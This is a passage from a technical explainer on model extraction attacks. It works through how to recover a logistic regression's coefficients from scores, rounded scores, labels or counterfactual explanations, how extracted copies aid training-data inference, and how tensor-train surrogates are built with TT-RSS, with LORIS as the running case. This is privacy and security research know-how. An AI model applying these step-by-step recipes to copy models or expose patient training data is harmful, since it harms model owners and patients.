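# Extracting classifiers through surrogate models: which parameters leak, and whether randomising the internal representation prevents it

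## What can be extracted from a classifier, and with what access

Model extraction is the reconstruction of a machine-learning model by someone who can send it inputs and read its outputs. The usual product is a surrogate, a second model built from those outputs to imitate the original. With simple models, the attacker can often also work out the original's internal parameters, and sometimes learn something about the people whose records were used in training. That last risk matters a great deal in medicine, where researchers like to publish their models but must keep patient records private. One proposed remedy is to publish, in place of the model, a tensor train that approximates it and has randomised internal parameters. A tensor train is a function of many variables written as a product of small matrices. How much this remedy can help depends on what information leaks from the original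 model and who can obtain it.

LORIS is a good test case. It is a public model that estimates how likely a cancer patient is to respond to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help immune cells kill tumour cells. It uses six inputs: the tumour's mutational burden, earlier chemotherapy or targeted therapy, blood albumin, the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes in the blood, age and cancer type. Chang, Cao and colleagues chose these from a longer list in *LORIS robustly predicts patient outcomes with immune checkpoint blockade therapy* (2024). Anyone can enter the values in a free web calculator on a US government site, announced in the National Cancer Institute's *NIH scientists develop AI tool to predict how cancer patients will respond* (2024).

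### Scores, labels and parameters

A classifier is a function that assigns a case to a class based on a description of the case. LORIS has two classes, responder and non-responder. Its score is a probability of response, and its label is the class obtained by comparing that score with a threshold, here 0.5. A query is one input together with the answer it gets. The parameters are the numbers in the function that training has set.

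LORIS is a logistic regression, about the simplest classifier in wide use. It adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its own coefficient, and squeezes the total $S$ into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-S})$. The total is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of response. Chang and colleagues printed the whole formula:

$$S = 0.0371\,T - 0.8775\,H + 0.5382\,A - 0.033\,R + 0.0049\,Y + C - 2.0886$$

Here $T$ is mutational burden (mutations per million DNA bases, capped at 50), $H$ is 1 for patients with earlier treatment and 0 for others, $A$ is albumin in grams per decilitre, $R$ is the neutrophil ratio (capped at 25) and $Y$ is age (capped at 85). $C$ is a constant for the cancer type, ranging from −1.1169 for pancreatic cancer to 0.55 for oesophageal. The five coefficients, sixteen cancer-type constants and the final constant, or intercept, make 22 parameters.

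A 60-year-old with non-small-cell lung cancer, a mutational burden of 10, albumin of 4.0, a neutrophil ratio of 4 and earlier chemotherapy has a logit of −0.28 and a score of 0.43, and is labelled a non-responder. At age 70, the same patient would score 0.44 and keep that label. Without the earlier chemotherapy, the 60-year-old would score 0.65 and the label would change. Changing any input that has a non-zero coefficient therefore changes the score, if only slightly. The label shows only which side of the threshold the patient falls on, so an attacker who sees only labels has to search for the inputs at which they change.

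A neural network computes layers of intermediate quantities between the inputs and the logit. Each hidden neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed non-linear function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For comparison with logistic regression, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, trained small networks on the same immunotherapy task, with two hidden layers of 19 neurons each. The networks take 21 inputs, because each cancer type has its own on-off input. Each network therefore has 818 parameters, with 418 in the first layer, 380 in the second and 20 at the output. In LORIS, earlier treatment changes the logit by −0.8775 whatever the other inputs are. No single weight in the network gives the effect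 of an input in this way.

### Three levels of access

An attacker with label-only access can send inputs and see the predicted class. With score access, the attacker sees the predicted probability. With parameter access, the attacker has the model's internal numbers and can also run it. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues call these levels binary black-box, continuous black-box and white-box.

Access to a model's parameters includes the ability to run it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call a model white-box if users can download it in a form suitable for local use. Someone with such a file can run any input through it as often as they like, without paying for the queries or having them logged. Each level of access therefore includes the one before it, because the scores can be computed from the parameters and the labels from the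 scores.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues built attacks that guess which of six patient cohorts a model learned from, and graded them by the share of correct guesses, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Against the unprotected neural networks, the attack that saw labels reached 0.74 and the attack that saw scores reached 0.86. The attack that read the parameters reached only 0.63, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of finding structure in so many parameters. That figure understates the risk of releasing the parameters, because the attack fed the 818 raw numbers to a second classifier and never ran the network. A real attacker with the parameters would run the network on the same 100 patients that the score attack used, and would also reach 0.86. Since anyone with the parameters can run the network, scrambling them can at best leave the holder of the file no better off than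 someone who can query the published model freely and see its scores.

Within a level of access, extraction also depends on the details of the interface. The LORIS calculator returns rounded probabilities, whereas the cloud services that Tramèr and colleagues examined returned high-precision ones, and some also accepted inputs with blank fields. Prices and query limits matter too, though less for small models. At the rate Google then charged, at least 50 cents per thousand queries, copying a typical logistic regression would have cost under ten cents.

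An attacker's prior knowledge is separate from their access. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the type of model and roughly how its developers trained it, has the candidate cohorts, and has the resources to train many models for practice. These assumptions are generous in general but fair for LORIS, whose developers published their code and data. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also lists side channels, such as response times and power consumption, that can leak information the interface does not expose. None of the three access levels covers these.

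Early work on extraction used labels, and later work used scores. Learning theorists had long studied what an algorithm can learn from labels on inputs of its own choosing, which they call membership queries. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, applied the idea to a spammer looking for the smallest change that would get a message through a filter. Although they did not aim for a perfect model of the filter, their method for continuous inputs recovers the weights of a linear classifier from labels alone, as closely as one likes, up to a common scale. Tramèr and colleagues then studied commercial prediction services that returned scores. They copied two logistic regression models that they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's service, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries. The copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. Three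 years later Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, recovered the weights of two-layer networks directly from high-precision outputs. By 2025 Zhao and colleagues could list attacks on language models, driving software and financial risk models. Much of that list consists of researchers' demonstrations, so it is better evidence of how widely the technique applies than of how often anyone uses it against a public interface.

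### Behaviour, parameters and training data

An attacker may want to copy the model's behaviour, recover its original parameters, or learn about its training data. An attack can succeed at one of these without achieving the others.

Jagielski and colleagues separate two aims in copying a classifier's behaviour: accuracy, which is being right about the task, and fidelity, which is agreeing with the original, mistakes included. Someone who wants to avoid paying for queries needs only accuracy, while someone who wants to study the original, such as an auditor, needs fidelity. If the original wrongly labels a patient a non-responder, the auditor needs the copy to repeat the mistake, but a correct label suits someone who only wants to avoid the fees. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that several models often reach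 nearly the same accuracy on a task while relying on different features, so a copy that is merely accurate may weigh the inputs differently from the original. The strictest form of fidelity is what Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input.

A surrogate can imitate a classifier without revealing its parameters. The surrogate may be a different kind of model, such as a tensor train that imitates a neural network, in which case its parameters do not correspond one to one with the original's. Whether the original's parameters can still be recovered from the surrogate depends on the original model. For a logistic regression, this is fairly easy if the scores are precise enough.

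The training data cannot be recovered from the parameters. Chang and colleagues trained LORIS on 964 patients and averaged the coefficients over 10,000 training runs. The 22 resulting numbers, given to at most four decimals, cannot determine 964 patient records, because a great many other data sets would have produced the same numbers. The coefficients can reflect the group as a whole, perhaps closely enough to tell which of several known cohorts the developers used. Identifying the cohort this way is a form of membership inference.

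Some models store training data in their parameters. Kernel logistic regression, a rather unusual type of model, makes predictions by comparing an input with certain training examples, which are among its parameters. Recovering the parameters therefore also recovers those examples. Tramèr and colleagues trained such a model with 20 images of handwritten digits as its stored examples, queried it, and solved 50,000 equations for 1,490 unknowns. The solution contained recognisable versions of the images.

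Training data can leak even when an attacker recovers no parameters. This case is more troubling for a publisher, because withholding the parameters does not prevent it. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues attacked ordinary logistic regressions with label-only access, recording only the predicted class for 100 patients. They got 82% of the cohort guesses right without reconstructing any of the attacked model's coefficients. The attacker first had to train many shadow models on known combinations of cohorts to learn how each combination affects the outputs.

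A good copy can still reduce the number of queries needed to attack the data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face-recognition model that had 412,160 parameters and covered 40 people. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face by querying the model directly, but it needed about 20,600 queries per face, or about 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by roughly a thousandth, then ran the reconstruction offline on the copy. The resulting faces looked the same as those from the original model. An auditor should therefore also treat ease of copying as a privacy finding, though a weaker one than a successful attack on the data.

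### Different parameters, same function

Queries have a limit that no amount of patience overcomes. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + 3x_2), \qquad S = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

For $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the neurons output 1 and 4, and the logit is −5. If we swap the two neurons, the first computes $\max(0, x_1 + 3x_2)$ and has output weight −2, and the second computes $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and has output weight 3. The parameters, listed in order, change from (2, −1, 1, 3, 3, −2) to (1, 3, 2, −1, −2, 3). Every entry is different, but the logit is the same for every input because the network adds the same two terms in a different order.

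A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's parameters that leaves its function unchanged. The networks in the immunotherapy study have two layers of 19 neurons. Each layer can be ordered in about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ ways, so swapping neurons within layers alone gives each network about $10^{34}$ equivalent versions. In ReLU networks, the function also stays the same if one multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, or adds a dead neuron that never contributes to the output.

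For this reason Jagielski and colleagues treat exact extraction, the recovery of the original weights themselves, as unattainable. Queries reveal only inputs and outputs, which are the same for all equivalent networks, so an attacker can at most find the family to which the original belongs, along with one member of it. One member is enough for most purposes, since it behaves identically to the original and the attacker can inspect it freely. But anyone who wants to compare a recovered network with the original has to line up the neurons and scales first. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known.

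Logistic regression has no hidden neurons to swap, and if the attacker can vary every input freely, only one set of coefficients fits the scores. A small ambiguity returns when the interface restricts the inputs. If a calculator built on the LORIS formula requires exactly one of the sixteen cancer types for each patient, adding 0.1 to all sixteen cancer-type constants and subtracting 0.1 from the intercept changes no patient's score. The attacker can still recover the differences between cancer types, but not the intercept by itself. Tensor trains allow far more changes of this kind, called gauge transformations, and the proposal to publish tensor trains with randomised parameters relies on them.

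## Reading the coefficients of a linear classifier from its outputs

Logistic regression is easy to extract because its logit is a linear function of the inputs. An attacker who sees a score $p$ can compute the logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which gives one linear equation in the unknown coefficients. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for all the coefficients. How well this works depends on whether the interface reports scores and how precisely it reports them.

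### Exact recovery from scores

A logistic regression with $d$ inputs has the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

where the $w_j$ are the coefficients and $b$ is the intercept. If every input is zero, only $b$ remains, so the logit at the zero input is the intercept. If the attacker then sets input $j$ to 1 and leaves the others at zero, the logit is $w_j + b$, and subtracting $b$ gives $w_j$. This takes one query for the intercept and one for each coefficient. A model with 21 coefficients and an intercept, like those in the immunotherapy study, takes 22.

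Many interfaces reject the zero input, since no patient has zero albumin. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues therefore also give a version that uses two permitted inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that differ only in feature $j$:

$$w_j = \frac{\text{logit}(x) - \text{logit}(x')}{x_j - x'_j}, \qquad b = \text{logit}(x) - (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d)$$

The same base patient can serve in every pair, so the attacker still needs 22 queries. This drops to 21 if the interface requires exactly one of sixteen cancer types. The attacker queries a base patient, changes the five other inputs one at a time, and then tries the fifteen other cancer types. The resulting 21 numbers are all that can be determined through such an interface, because it never reveals the intercept separately.

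The inputs do not have to be chosen this carefully. Tramèr and colleagues point out that $d+1$ random inputs almost always work, because they give $d+1$ independent equations in $d+1$ unknowns. Fewer are never enough. The attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them as one batch. The number of queries needed depends only on the number of features $d$, so a larger training set does not make the model harder to copy.

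### A model with two features

Take a model with two on-off inputs, coefficients 1 and 2, and intercept −1. It has four possible inputs:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score | Logit | Score to two decimals | Logit of the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | 0.27 | −0.995 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.995 |
| (1, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.992 |

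With unrounded scores, the first row gives $b = -1$, the second gives $w_1 = 0 - (-1) = 1$, and the third gives $w_2 = 1 - (-1) = 2$. The attacker needs only these three queries but can use the fourth as a check. The recovered parameters correctly predict its logit, $1 + 2 - 1 = 2$. If the two inputs interacted, the prediction would be wrong, and the attacker would know that the model is not a plain logistic regression.

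With scores rounded to two decimals, the same subtractions give $b = -0.995$, $w_1 = 0.995$ and $w_2 = 1.989$, all about half a per cent too small in magnitude. Rounding could have caused somewhat larger errors. A reported 0.27 can stand for anything from 0.265 to 0.275, so from the three rounded scores we can only be sure that $w_1$ is between 0.95 and 1.04 and $w_2$ is between 1.94 and 2.04.

### What rounding costs the attacker

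The damage from rounding depends on where the score lies, because the logit changes with the score at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dp}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}$$

The slope of the logit with respect to $p$ is 4 at $p = 0.5$ and about 101 at $p = 0.99$. Rounding to two decimals moves a score by at most 0.005, which shifts the logit by at most 0.02 at $p = 0.5$ but by roughly 0.5 at $p = 0.99$. A reported score of 0.99 is therefore consistent with any logit from 4.18 to 5.29, and a score of 1.00 with any logit above 5.29.

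Suppose the toy model had the same coefficients but an intercept of 4. Its first three scores would round to 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. The attacker would estimate $w_1$ as 0.70, but the rounded scores would fit any value from 0 to 1.63. The attacker could not estimate $w_2$, because the logit of 1 is infinite, and could only infer a lower bound of about 1.1.

An attacker who can choose the inputs freely can avoid much of this by starting from a case that scores near 0.5 and changing one input as far as possible. Suppose a model adds 0.005 to the logit for each year of age. Patients aged 60 and 61 will usually get the same rounded score, so comparing them doesn't reveal the coefficient. Between ages 20 and 80 the logit changes by 0.3, and the rounding error of at most about 0.04 is spread over 60 years, so the attacker can estimate the coefficient to within about 0.0007. If the interface rejects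 an input of all zeros, the intercept is harder to estimate, because its error includes the error in every coefficient multiplied by the size of the corresponding input.

With a continuous input, the attacker can do better by searching for the value at which the reported score changes from 0.50 to 0.51. The unrounded score there is 0.505, and its logit is 0.0200. Each search gives an equation as precise as the inputs the interface accepts, so rounding makes the attacker send more queries but does not hide the coefficients.

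Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect of rounding on logistic regressions with more than two classes, without using such searches. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to their attack. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels. Of the services they studied, BigML reported five decimals and Amazon sixteen significant digits. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also recovered usable coefficients from the rounded probabilities on the LORIS web page.

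### The 2016 attacks on commercial services

Tramèr and colleagues first tried the equations on two-class logistic regressions they had trained locally on public data. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the originals' by less than a billionth.

The attacks on Amazon's service needed more queries:

| Training data | Queries | Time (seconds) | Price |
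|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (synthetic, 2 classes) | 278 | 28 | $0.03 |
| Iris (flowers, 3 classes) | 644 | 68 | $0.07 |
| Digits (handwriting, 10 classes) | 650 | 70 | $0.07 |
| Adult (income, 2 classes) | 1,485 | 149 | $0.15 |

Part of the reason is the number of classes. The digits model has 64 coefficients and an intercept for each of ten digits, or 650 parameters in total, and the attack used one query per parameter.

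The other three models needed extra queries because Amazon transformed the inputs first. By default, it sorted each numerical input into bins and gave every bin its own coefficient. The attackers had to find the edges of the bins by varying one input until the score jumped. Amazon chose the bins to hold equal numbers of training records, so their edges also reveal roughly how the training data are distributed. If a user left a field blank, Amazon set all the features derived from it to zero. Once the attackers knew the bins, they could therefore isolate a single unknown by filling in only one field, as in the zero-input method.

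BigML let its customers charge others for predictions from decision trees, to which the equations do not apply. A tree sends each input down a series of branches to a leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same score. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf and varied the inputs to find where the score changed. They exactly copied a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves, using 1,722 queries with complete inputs or 1,150 when they left some fields blank.

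### What labels alone give away

If the interface returns only labels, the attacker can look for the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. With a threshold of 0.5, the logit is zero there. If the inputs of the toy model were continuous, its boundary would be the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 1$. The label would change at $x_1 = 1$ when $x_2$ is zero, and at $x_2 = 0.5$ when $x_1$ is zero. Since $x_2$ reaches the boundary at half the value, its coefficient must be twice that of $x_1$.

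Labels cannot reveal the overall scale of the coefficients. A model with coefficients 10 and 20 and intercept −10 has the same boundary as the original and gives each input the same label as the original, but its score at the zero input is 0.00005 instead of 0.269. Labels therefore reveal the direction of the coefficients, meaning their signs and ratios, and the position of the boundary, but not how sharply the probability rises as an input crosses it. A single precise score away from the boundary would determine the scale. Scores rounded to two decimals would also be enough, because they show where the probability crosses known values such as 0.495 and 0.505, and the distance between two such crossings determines the scale.

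Lowd and Meek's method starts from one input of each class. It changes the first input into the second, one feature at a time, until the label flips. The feature that flipped it must have a non-zero coefficient, and a binary search on that feature finds the boundary. The attacker then moves one unit away from the boundary along that feature and finds how far each other feature has to move to flip the label back. In the toy model, half a unit of $x_2$ offsets one unit of $x_1$, which again gives a ratio of 2.

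Each step of a binary search halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten more labels per coefficient give about three more decimal digits. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) compares this with learning from random examples. To learn a linear classifier with $d$ inputs to error $\varepsilon$, a learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ random labelled examples. A learner that chooses which examples to have labelled needs only about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, under certain assumptions about the input distribution.

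The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on whether they can make up inputs or have to pick them from a fixed list. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) describes a case where the listed points lie along a curve and a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. An attacker restricted to that list might have to query every point, whereas one who can choose any input can learn a linear classifier in two dimensions exponentially faster. A calculator that accepts any values lets the attacker choose inputs freely.

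In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, the Lowd–Meek method took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly 50 times as many as solving equations from scores. They also trained a copy on some labelled queries, asked for more labels where the copy was least certain, and retrained it. After 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the original on more than 99% of the inputs tested, which is enough for a surrogate but does not determine the coefficients as precisely. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the cost of extracting most linear classifiers from labels at $0.09, or $3.65 if the service gave random wrong answers at a fixed rate. At Amazon's rate of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, those amounts pay for about 900 and 36,500 queries. Withholding scores therefore makes extracting a linear model slower, but it is still cheap.

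On-off inputs are an obstacle because a binary search needs values in between. In the original toy model, if a score of exactly 0.5 counts as negative, the two input combinations with $x_2 = 0$ get a negative label and the two with $x_2 = 1$ get a positive one. These are the labels the model would give if $w_1$ were zero, so no number of queries will reveal that it is 1. Lowd and Meek prove that when all the inputs are on-off, even deciding whether a given input ever changes the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An input with a very small coefficient matters only if some combination of the others brings the score almost exactly to the threshold, and there may be too many combinations to try.

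One continuous input is usually enough to get around this. For example, a classifier with a continuous input $x_1$ and an on-off input $x_2$ might change its label at $x_1 = 1$ when $x_2$ is off and at $x_1 = -1$ when it is on. The shift of 2 means that $w_2$ is twice $w_1$. This works only if the interface accepts values of $x_1$ on both sides of each of these points. Clinical models that mix blood measurements with yes-or-no questions are therefore more exposed than those with only yes-or-no questions.

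### Counterfactual explanations

Some interfaces explain a decision by returning a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that an income $3,000 higher would have been enough. Applying that change to the input gives the nearest point on the decision boundary, so an attacker doesn't have to search for it.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out how many such answers reveal a linear model, including logistic regression. The number depends on how the interface measures the size of a change. If it uses straight-line distance, one counterfactual gives the whole boundary. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the change is proportional to the coefficients. In the toy model with continuous inputs, the counterfactual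 for (0, 0) is (0.2, 0.4), so the coefficients are in the ratio 1 to 2. Because the counterfactual lies on the boundary, it also gives the intercept, up to the common scale. One ordinary label then shows which side is positive.

If the interface instead adds up the changes to the separate inputs, it tends to change only the most effective one. The counterfactual for (0, 0) is then (0, 0.5), which shows that $x_2$ has the larger coefficient, but $w_1$ could have either sign and any magnitude up to that of $w_2$. The attacker needs more points on the boundary, and Otto and colleagues give a procedure that normally takes $p+1$ counterfactuals for $p$ inputs. The same count applies if the interface measures a change by its largest single component. For 21 inputs this means 22 queries, as many as exact scores would take, and the attacker still does not learn the coefficients' scale.

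A robust counterfactual adds a safety margin, so that the decision stays reversed even if the new input shifts slightly in any direction. The counterfactual no longer lies on the boundary, but an attacker who knows the size of the margin can correct for it. One robust counterfactual and one label are then enough for straight-line distance, and $p+1$ of each are enough for the other two measures, so the margin at most doubles the number of queries.

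These bounds assume that every input is continuous and unrestricted, and that the interface always returns the smallest change. Real systems often search for a good counterfactual without guaranteeing the best one, and they may exclude changes to inputs such as age. An approximate counterfactual might not lie on the boundary, and the direction of the change might not match the coefficients. The counterfactual would still give an attacker with label access a second input with the opposite label, which the Lowd–Meek search needs to start.

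## Building a tensor-train surrogate from sampled queries

An attacker can build a tensor-train surrogate from a model's inputs and outputs alone, so the same procedure can copy a logistic regression or a neural network. Solving equations for the coefficients requires the original model to have a simple formula that the attacker knows. But the surrogate takes far more queries, up to 110,000 for a logistic regression like those in the immunotherapy study, compared with 22 to solve for the coefficients.

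### The tensor-train format

Take a function of $n$ variables, each with $d$ possible values. A complete table of its outputs has $d^n$ entries. A tensor train replaces the table with a product of small matrices:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = G_1(x_1)\,G_2(x_2)\cdots G_n(x_n)$$

Each variable has a core, which is a set of $d$ matrices, and the variable's value selects one of them. The matrices in the first core are $1 \times r$, those in the last are $r \times 1$, and the rest are $r \times r$, where $r$ is the rank, so the product of the selected matrices is a single number. Oseledets (2011) named the format in *Tensor-train decomposition*, and physicists call it a matrix product state.

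A tensor train with $n$ cores, dimension $d$ and rank $r$ stores about $n\,d\,r^2$ numbers. The surrogates that Pareja Monturiol and colleagues built for logistic regressions have 22 cores, one for each of the 21 inputs and one for the predicted class. With $d = 2$ and rank 2, they store 168 numbers, compared with 4,194,304 entries in the full table. The surrogates for neural networks use rank 5 and store 1,020 numbers. The original logistic regressions have 22 parameters and the neural networks have 818, so the conversion doesn't save space.

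To evaluate a tensor train, one takes the row from the first core and multiplies it by the selected matrix of each later core in turn. At every stage the result is a row of $r$ numbers, which has to carry everything about the earlier variables that still affects the output. For the logit of a logistic regression, two numbers are enough: a constant 1 and the running total. The toy model from the previous section, with coefficients 1 and 2 and intercept −1, has the logit

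$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2x_2 - 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = x_1 + 2x_2 - 1$$

A third input with coefficient $w_3$ would add a matrix in the middle:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & w_3x_3 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by the matrix for $x_3$ adds $w_3x_3$ to the running total and leaves the 1 unchanged. The logit of any logistic regression is therefore a tensor train of rank 2, however many inputs it has. The probability generally isn't, because it is an S-shaped function of the total, so a rank-2 surrogate can only approximate it.

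The rank limits how strongly the variables can interact. At rank 1, the function is a product of separate functions of each variable, so changing one input multiplies the output by the same factor whatever the others are. More generally, for the link between the first $k$ variables and the rest, the full table of values can be arranged as a matrix with a row for each combination of the first $k$ variables and a column for each combination of the others. Oseledets showed that the rank of this matrix, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is the smallest rank the tensor train can have at that link, and that a single tensor train achieves the smallest rank at every link.

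His proof also gives a way to construct the tensor train, but it starts from the full table. This is feasible for 22 two-valued variables, where the table has about four million entries, but not for 500, where it has about $3 \times 10^{150}$. The methods below sample a small part of the table and infer the rest.

The tensor-train format makes some calculations easy, such as getting a model for one type of cancer. One fixes the cancer-type inputs and multiplies their matrices into a neighbouring core, which leaves a shorter tensor train. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues used this to examine how each input affects predictions for different cancers, without training new models.

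### Continuous inputs and probabilities

Age and albumin do not come from a short list of values, so a core cannot hold a separate matrix for each one. An embedding solves this by turning the input into a few numbers. The embedding $[1, x]$ turns $x$ into the pair 1 and $x$, and the core stores two matrices, $A$ and $B$, which combine into $A + xB$. Here $d$ counts the functions in the embedding, so $d = 2$. With two inputs, such a tensor train computes

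$$a + b\,x_1 + c\,x_2 + e\,x_1x_2$$

With 21 inputs, the polynomial has a coefficient for every product of distinct inputs, about two million in total, and the tensor train stores them in compressed form. For on-off inputs, the embedding $[1, x]$ loses nothing, because $A$ and $A + B$ can be any two matrices. For continuous inputs, the output with this embedding must be a straight line in each input when the others are fixed. Adding $x^2$ to the embedding would allow a curve but would require a third matrix per core.

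A straight line can drop below zero, where it no longer gives a valid probability. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues therefore follow the Born rule of quantum mechanics, in which a probability is the square of another quantity. Their tensor train approximates the square root of the model's score, so squaring its output gives an estimate of the score that is never negative. The square can still exceed 1, but the surrogate has an output for each class, and dividing each square by the sum of the squares turns them into probabilities.

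### Filling in a table from three entries

With two on-off inputs, the toy model's scores form a two-by-two table:

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 0.500 | 0.881 |

Suppose an attacker queries the input (0, 0), called a pivot, and the two inputs that differ from it in one place. This gives the first row and first column of the table, but not the entry for (1, 1). If the table had rank one, the second row would be a multiple of the first. From the first column, that multiple would be 0.500/0.269, or 1.86, so the missing entry would be 0.731 × 1.86 = 1.36. This is above 1, so it can't be a probability, and the true score is 0.881.

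The prediction fails because the inputs' effects on the score do not multiply. Switching on $x_1$ raises the score by 86% when $x_2$ is off but by only 20% when $x_2$ is on. Taking square roots first and squaring the result gives 1.36 again, because the root of a product is the product of the roots.

With both (0, 0) and (1, 1) as pivots, the attacker queries all four inputs, so it is trivial that a rank-two tensor train reproduces the table exactly. In a 100-by-100 table of rank two, however, two suitable rows and two suitable columns contain 396 entries and determine the other 9,604. *Learning Feynman Diagrams with Tensor Trains* (2022) extends this to many variables, where a tensor train built from correctly chosen pivots is exact if the table has rank $r$ at every link.

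### The steps of TT-RSS

The surrogates in the immunotherapy study come from TT-RSS (tensor train via recursive sketching from samples). Pareja Monturiol, Pozas-Kerstjens and Pérez-García (2025), in *Tensorization of neural networks for improved privacy and interpretability*, adapted this algorithm from *Generative modeling via tensor train sketching* (2022). A sketch is a random combination of a table's rows or columns. Computing a sketch for a general function requires evaluating every entry of the table, and the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of variables. TT-RSS takes its rows and columns only from a set of $N$ pivots.

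The pivots are complete inputs, such as the records of 50 patients. They mark out the part of the input space where the surrogate has to be accurate. For each variable $k$, the algorithm splits every pivot into a left part, with the variables before $k$, and a right part, with the variables after it.

It then queries every combination of a left part, a value of variable $k$ and a right part. If the inputs of LORIS come in the same order as in its formula, one albumin query might combine patient 7's mutational burden and treatment, an albumin value of 4.0, and patient 31's neutrophil ratio, age and cancer type. Most of these queries don't match any patient in the data.

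The recombined queries are essential. In a matrix with the left parts as rows and the right parts as columns, the real patients fill in little more than the diagonal, because two patients rarely have exactly the same measurements. The rank depends on the other entries, which the recombined queries fill in. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues warn that a tensor train built from the answers for the pivots alone would be wrong. For a continuous variable, the algorithm also fits the embedding at this stage, using least squares to compute the coefficients of 1 and $x$ from the answers at two or more values of $x$.

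The next step multiplies the answers by a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles, so that each new column is a mixture of all the right parts. The algorithm can then keep only some of the columns and still retain most of the information, whereas dropping unmixed columns would discard some pivots entirely. Keeping fewer columns reduces the computation in later steps and requires no more queries. If the algorithm keeps all the columns, the mixing does not affect the surrogate's outputs.

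The algorithm then sets the rank using a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices whose sizes are the singular values. It keeps only the largest few. The user can cap how many it keeps or ask for enough to reach a given share of the sum of the singular values, such as 99%. The toy table has singular values of 1.27 and 0.10, so the first accounts for 93% of the sum and a 99% rule would keep both. Cutting the rank keeps the cores small and removes variation caused by the user's choice of pivots.

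It remains to find the cores. After the cut, the algorithm has $r$ numbers summarising each pivot's left part before variable $k$, and another $r$ numbers for that left part extended by each value of the variable. The core is whatever turns the first set of numbers into the second:

$$A_{k-1}\,G_k = B_k$$

Here $A_{k-1}$ holds the summaries before variable $k$, and $B_k$ holds the summaries after it. The algorithm computes both from the sampled answers. Computing the left-hand side from the cores already found would carry any error in one core into the equations for the next. With 50 pivots and rank 2, there are up to 50 equations for every two unknowns, so usually no core satisfies them all, and the algorithm takes the least-squares solution. A single pass from left to right gives all the cores.

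The toy table shows why it is worth having more pivots than the rank. Here are the results when TT-RSS works directly on the scores:

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | True score | Pivot (0, 0), rank 1 | Pivots (0, 0) and (1, 1), rank 1 | Pivots (0, 0) and (1, 1), rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.341 | 0.269 |
| (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.696 | 0.731 |
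| (1, 1) | 0.881 | 1.359 | 0.908 | 0.881 |

The two rank-one surrogates are the same size, but the second pivot reduces the largest error from 0.48 to 0.07. The algorithm now finds the rank-one table with the smallest total squared error, spreading the error over all four entries instead of matching any score exactly.

### Searching for good pivots

Cross interpolation, or TT-CI, is an older way to build a tensor train from queries. It goes back to *TT-cross approximation for multidimensional arrays* (2010). It uses only as many pivots as the rank, but it searches for good ones. For a single matrix, it takes $r$ columns $C$, $r$ rows $R$ and the small matrix $\hat{A}$ where they cross, and approximates the whole as

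$$A \approx C\,\hat{A}^{-1}R$$

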